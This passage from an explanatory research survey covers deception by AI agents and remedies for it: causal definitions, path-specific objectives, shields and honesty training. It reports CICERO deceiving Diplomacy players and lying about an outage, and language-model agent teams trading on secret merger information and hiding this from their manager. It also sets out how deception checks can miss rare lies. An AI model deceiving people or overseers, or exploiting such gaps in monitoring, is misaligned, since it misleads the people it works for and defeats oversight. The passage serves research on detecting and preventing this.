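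Such a record would also have to follow the agent. Suppose that agents in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example refuse to cooperate with anyone known to have defected, but a defector can return under a new name. An agent that defects and renames itself every round earns 1 per round, compared with 3/4 for an honest agent. The others can remove this advantage by defecting against every newcomer for one round. The defector then alternates between 1/4 and 1, averaging 0.625, which is less than an honest agent earns. But every honest newcomer also loses 1/2 in its first round, and the defence works only if the others can tell a newcomer from an agent they already know.

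## Constraining the agent that might deceive

Most of the protections so far assume a deceiver is present and limit what it can gain or what its target can lose. A developer can also restrict the agent that might deceive, by training it to have no reason to mislead anyone or by adding a monitor that blocks deceptive behaviour. Both approaches need a definition of deception that a program can check.

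### Deception in a causal game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) offers such a definition. A *structural causal game* is a diagram of a game, together with the probabilities that govern it. The diagram has nodes for chance events, for the agents' decisions and for their payoffs. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what an agent observes before it decides. Because the arrows are causal, one can work out what an agent would have done if it had observed something else, or if another agent's decision had been fixed in advance.

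Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through these alternatives, without looking inside the agent:

- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known it was false.
- An agent *intends* to bring about another agent's decision if that decision was its reason for acting. Had the decision been certain anyway, the agent would have done something else.

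A signaller S then deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Their example is a small war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then attacks or holds back. The signaller gets 2 if the target holds back, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

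Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. An honest signaller, which retreats when weak, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A signaller that always defends does better, averaging 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The target still does best by sparing defenders, because nine out of ten of them are strong. The target's policy and the always-defend policy therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

When the signaller is weak, this equilibrium meets all three conditions. The signaller defends only to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and earn 1 more if the target were certain not to attack. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, and would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the definition above it does not believe that it is strong.

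The deception lowers the target's average payoff from 1 to 0.9. The target could secure 0.9 by never attacking, so 0.9 is also its minimax value. A guarantee based on that value would therefore allow the deception.

The target's "false belief" is also unusual. A target that knows the signaller always defends will correctly assign a 90% chance that the signaller is strong. Ward and colleagues still count this belief as false when the signaller is weak, because the target acts as though it were certain that the signaller is strong. They acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale.

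### Honest mistakes and misleading truths

The third condition excludes honest mistakes. Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99% of the time. If the umpire mistakenly believes a ball was in and calls it in, the player acquires a false belief, but the umpire has not deceived anyone. They also exclude a submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield to another submarine over a noisy channel, because it does not intend the other to misunderstand.

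None of the conditions for deception requires a false statement. Suppose an agent in Cleanup truthfully reports that the waste was dangerously high this morning, but leaves out that a third agent has since cleaned the aquifer. The receiver sets off to clean, and the sender eats the apples the receiver left behind. The true report is deceptive because the sender wanted the receiver to leave, the receiver acted as though the waste were still high, and the sender knew that it wasn't. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, note that some top players of the negotiation game Diplomacy deceive without ever saying anything untrue.

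*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, sets a stricter standard. It calls a policy *truthful* about a variable if the target always ends up acting as though it had observed the variable itself. Omissions can violate this standard, even when the signaller lacks the missing information too. The paper proves that a truthful signaller gives its target the highest possible payoff, provided that the signaller affects this payoff only through the target's own decisions. In the war game, the honest submarine's policy gives the target its maximum payoff of 1 but would not count as truthful, because noise can make the target act differently than it would if it knew where the mines were.

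### Removing the reward for misleading

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) showed how to train an agent that gains nothing by influencing a chosen part of its environment. They call this part *delicate* if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs.

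An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the causal diagram contains a path from its action, through that variable, to its reward. Ordinary training counts the reward from every path. A *path-specific objective* leaves out whatever comes through the delicate variables. The agent maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)] instead of E[U(a, Z_a)],

where U is the agent's return, a is the action it is considering, Z stands for the delicate variables and ā is a default action. The calculation lets the action change everything except Z, which keeps the value it would have had under the default. The action then has no path to the reward through Z, so the agent has no incentive to control Z.

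In one experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The path-specific agent takes the long route, because its training computes every reward as if the person were still in the way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent will take the short route.

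In the war game, the delicate variable is the target's decision. Training holds that decision fixed, so defending no longer prevents an attack. The only remaining difference for a weak signaller is that it gets 1 for retreating and 0 for defending, so it retreats and reveals its type.

This works because the signaller's other reward happens to favour honesty. If weak signallers also preferred to defend, a path-specific signaller would always defend, and the target would lose the same 0.1 as before. Under the causal definition this would no longer be deception, since the signaller would have defended anyway. Farquhar and colleagues' proof covers only the agent's incentive, and they warn that the agent may still affect the delicate variables as a side effect. Whether these side effects are harmless depends on the environment, and they describe proving that they are harmless as an open challenge.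 In a simulated recommender system, their method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Path-specific objectives can also remove useful influence. If a designer treated the partner's learning as delicate, LOLA would lose the shaping term that leads it to reciprocate, and LIO agents would have no incentive to reward other agents.

### Checking whole policies

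Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, compared path-specific objectives with a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces whatever would violate a formal specification. Many shields check one action at a time. This one checks whole policies during training:

1. It starts with a reference policy that is known to be honest.
2. When training produces a better-paying policy, the shield goes through every possible outcome of the chance events and tests for the three conditions of deception.
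3. If all three hold in any case, the shield rejects the new policy. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference.

The researchers tried both methods on the war game and on a betting game. In the betting game, the signaller sees a number X, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a number to the target, which bets on X. The signaller earns something when the bet is right. One time in ten, it would earn more if the target bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The target cannot tell when this happens, so it does best by always following the signal.

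Without a remedy, the signaller learned to deceive in both games. The shield and the path-specific objective both prevented this, and in the war game both also found the best honest policy. In the betting game, only the shield found it. All of the signaller's reward in that game comes through the target's bet, so the path-specific objective removed that reward and the signaller learned nothing.

The target's chance of winning its bet follows from the rules:

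| Signaller's policy | Deceptive? | Target bets correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (with the shield) | No | 100% |
| Misleads when this pays more (no remedy) | Yes | 90% |
| Uninformative (path-specific objective) | No | 33% |

The path-specific objective therefore leaves the target much worse off than the deception did.

### What each remedy has to know

The shield's check is exact because it covers every case, but this requires a complete model of the game. The war game has two cases and the betting game has six, but a game with ten chance variables, each with ten possible values, would have ten billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample instead, but this would weaken the guarantee. If 3,000 random cases contain no deception, one can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than 0.1% of cases, so an agent that deceives only in rare but valuable cases could still pass.

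The shield also needs an honest policy to start from and a list of propositions to check. It checks only those propositions, so an agent that tells the truth about the waste level might still deceive others about who cleaned last. The experiments held the target's policy fixed. A target that keeps learning may form different beliefs from the same signal, so the shield would have to repeat the check.

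A path-specific objective requires a correct causal diagram, but not a list of lies. The signaller may also be able to influence the target through a third agent that passes on what it hears. If the designer removes only the direct path, the signaller can still gain by misleading the third agent. The designer must also choose the default values for the delicate variables. Farquhar and colleagues show that even inaccurate defaults remove the incentive, as long as they do not depend on the agent's action. Calculating the objective correctly is harder because, over more than one step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect. The designer then needs a simulator or further assumptions.

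Both methods depend on what the designer can infer about beliefs and intentions. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify either.

### Why "never collide" is easier to enforce

Shields work better for physical safety. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues write their rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" (□), "next" (○) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. The rule "unsafe states never occur" becomes □¬unsafe, where ¬ means "not".

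For two robots in a corridor, blue on the left and orange on the right, let d be blue's position minus orange's. Part of the rule against collisions is

□¬(d = 0 ∨ (d = −1 ∧ the moves are (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay))),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and each pair gives blue's move first. It forbids the robots to share a square, and when they are next to each other, it also forbids the moves that would bring them together.

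To build the shield, the designer supplies a rough model of how moves change the distance. A program turns the model and the rule into a game between the agents and their environment. It then finds the *winning region*, the set of all states from which the agents can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. During learning, the shield allows a joint move if it keeps the agents in this region. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint move that changes as few agents' choices as possible. For example, if the blue robot stays while the orange one tries to move left into it, the shield makes both stay.

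ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove that agents under such a shield never violate the rule. The proof requires the rough model to be right about everything that matters for safety, but it holds however the agents learn. In two navigation tasks with four agents, a standard algorithm caused about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes without shields, and none with them. Penalising collisions more heavily was not enough, because some learners kept colliding, and on two maps they avoided the penalty by giving up on their destinations.

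A single shield for the whole group quickly becomes too large as the group grows. With five moves per agent, two agents have 25 joint moves and ten agents have almost ten million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, so for larger groups they divided the space among several smaller shields.

"Never deceive" is harder to specify because it depends on more than visible events. Suppose two umpires each call a ball in when it was out, one by mistake and the other on purpose. The two matches may look identical, yet only the second umpire deceived the player. A temporal-logic formula about the visible events cannot distinguish the two matches, because it is true of both or of neither. One would have to know what each umpire believed or would have done in other circumstances, which requires comparing the match with hypothetical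 ones.

Some narrower rules can be written down. If the shield can see the aquifer, it can enforce

□(report of high waste → the waste is high).

This rule stops false alarms, whether deliberate or mistaken, but it doesn't stop an agent from misleading others with true statements or by staying silent. A shield could also require an agent to carry out any action it has promised. The shield would then have to look ahead, because an agent that promised incompatible moves to two partners would have no safe action left. It would prevent this by blocking the second promise, which keeps the agent in the winning region.

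### Newer shields and tests

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the need for an accurate model by allowing a range of possible transition probabilities. It requires the rule to hold with a chosen probability in the worst case within that range. The paper proves that its shield admits every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. If the designer learns the range from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence. This would be difficult to apply to deception, because the samples would have to describe how a target responds to messages, and those responses can change while the designer is collecting the samples.

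Researchers are also looking for shields that scale to more agents. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives shields to agents that each see only part of the environment, and in its best configurations the agents reached many of their targets with no collisions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) discusses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each agent relies on stated assumptions about the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds shields from separate parts. However, a proof that assumes the car ahead will keep its lane does not protect against a car that leaves its lane.

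A shield can instead assume the worst about other agents. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. With a shield computed against the worst the adversary could do, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Such a shield protects the potential victim whether or not the adversary is honest, as long as the victim sees the adversary's true position.

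Where no proof is possible, developers can search for failures. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a search for starting positions from which agents with a shared reward expect very different returns. If one agent expects 100 and another 20, their policies may be incompatible. In most of the configurations tried, this method exposed more failures than random or genetic search, but it does not bound the number that remain. It would also need to be changed for social dilemmas, where agents have different rewards and can expect different returns without anything being wrong.

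### CICERO and its promises

Developers of language agents usually try to make them honest through training. Researchers at Meta did this with CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online league.

CICERO plans moves for itself and the player it is talking to, then writes messages that match the plan. To teach it how messages relate to moves, the researchers used games in which a lie detector classified players as truthful about their orders. They describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

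This design ties a message to CICERO's plan at the time of writing, but CICERO makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message. It can therefore make a sincere promise and then change its mind. When it chooses its final move, it maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected value of move a and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would make that move after the same conversation. The weight λ is only 0.003. If a promise makes a move 100 times less likely, the move loses just 0.003 × ln 100 ≈ 0.014 in this comparison, so even a small expected gain can outweigh the promise.

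CICERO also rejects messages that would lower the expected value of its planned move, partly to avoid revealing an attack to its victim. It thus withholds messages to influence other players, and a path-specific objective would remove this kind of influence.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues later read transcripts of CICERO's games for their 2023 survey *AI Deception* (not the 2025 survey with the same short title) and found cases of deception that a change of mind cannot explain. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany it was ready to attack. In another game, it explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

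These examples show that CICERO could deceive, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this in 24 new games between CICERO and human players. Their program extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the moves that followed. It flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to humans as broken commitments, compared with 1.5% of messages between humans. Both figures are rough, because only about half of the flagged messages were real breaches and the program missed 29% of the breaches it was looking for. It also could not detect broken alliances that involved no specific move. CICERO probably kept its promises more often than people did, but nothing in its training limits how often it breaks them or how important the broken promises are.

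### PACT

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested honesty training on teams of language models. Each team managed a simulated investment portfolio and received secret information about a coming merger. One agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third decided whether to trade and reported to a manager. A run counted as *persistent deception* if the team traded on the secret, hid this in its report and kept hiding it when the manager asked directly. Another language model judged the results.

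The tests covered seven models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure. Teams continued to deceive in 62% of runs, compared with 31% for single agents. The agents had no instructions to use the secret or to hide it.

The researchers' method, PACT, has three stages:

1. They train a small model on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie. None of the examples involve insider trading. This model becomes the teacher.
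2. They train the student, which is often a larger model, on the same examples.
3. The student writes its own answers to new prompts. At each word or part of a word, training moves the student's probabilities for what comes next towards the teacher's.

The third stage minimises the *reverse KL divergence*, Σ π_student log(π_student/π_teacher), summed over all possible continuations. It is large when the student assigns high probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. Suppose the manager asks about the merger, and the teacher assigns 99% probability to an admission and 1% to a denial. A student that assigns 50% to each has a divergence of about 1.61, while one that assigns 90% to the admission has a divergence of about 0.14. Because the student generates the text, training corrects it in the situations that its own answers lead to.

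The table shows the share of all runs that ended in persistent deception.

| | Before training | After honesty examples | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams under "existential pressure" | 87% | 51% | 28% |

PACT reduced persistent deception for every model, with little loss of ability. Scores on three standard tests fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. But teams still deceived the manager in about one run in seven, and in a quarter of runs when instructed to be ruthless. The last stage did not help in every case. In one model's teams, persistent deception rose slightly, from 12% to 14%, when the risk of being caught was high.

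Much of the improvement came from agents trading on the secret less often. Honesty training taught them to avoid this misconduct more than to admit it. Before training, teams made the trade in 68% of runs and kept hiding it in 62%, or about nine out of ten trades. After training on the honesty examples, they made it in 37% of runs and kept hiding it in 30%, or about eight out of ten trades.

These rates apply only to the situations tested. More runs would make the estimates more precise, but would not show how the same models behave under untested kinds of pressure. The training objective also averages over text the student writes, so a student can score well and still lie in rare cases.

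### Agents whose developers do not take part

Path-specific objectives, deception checks and honesty training restrict only the agents whose developers use them. A shield against deception protects other people's agents from the agent that carries it, unlike a payoff floor, which protects its owner from any opponent in its threat model. In the war game, an honest signaller earns 2.8 instead of 2.9, so a developer who cares only about the signaller's payoff has a reason to leave the shield out.

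Honesty may not earn an agent better treatment. The human players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games knew that an AI was taking part. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, about twice the rate for messages from other humans, although CICERO appears to have broken fewer commitments than the humans did. By their own account, they also lied more often to CICERO, in about 5.3% of their messages to it compared with 2.0% of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because the players believed CICERO would not hold a grudge.

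A developer might still restrict an agent to make it credible, since a biased sender of cheap talk gains if it can commit to telling the truth. But the receiver has to know about the commitment, and an agent's claim to have a shield could be false. The receiver would need to inspect the agent, or the operator of the shared environment would have to run the shield for every agent. Park and colleagues propose that regulators require risk assessments for AI systems capable of deception, which would cover developers who have no commercial reason to restrict their agents.
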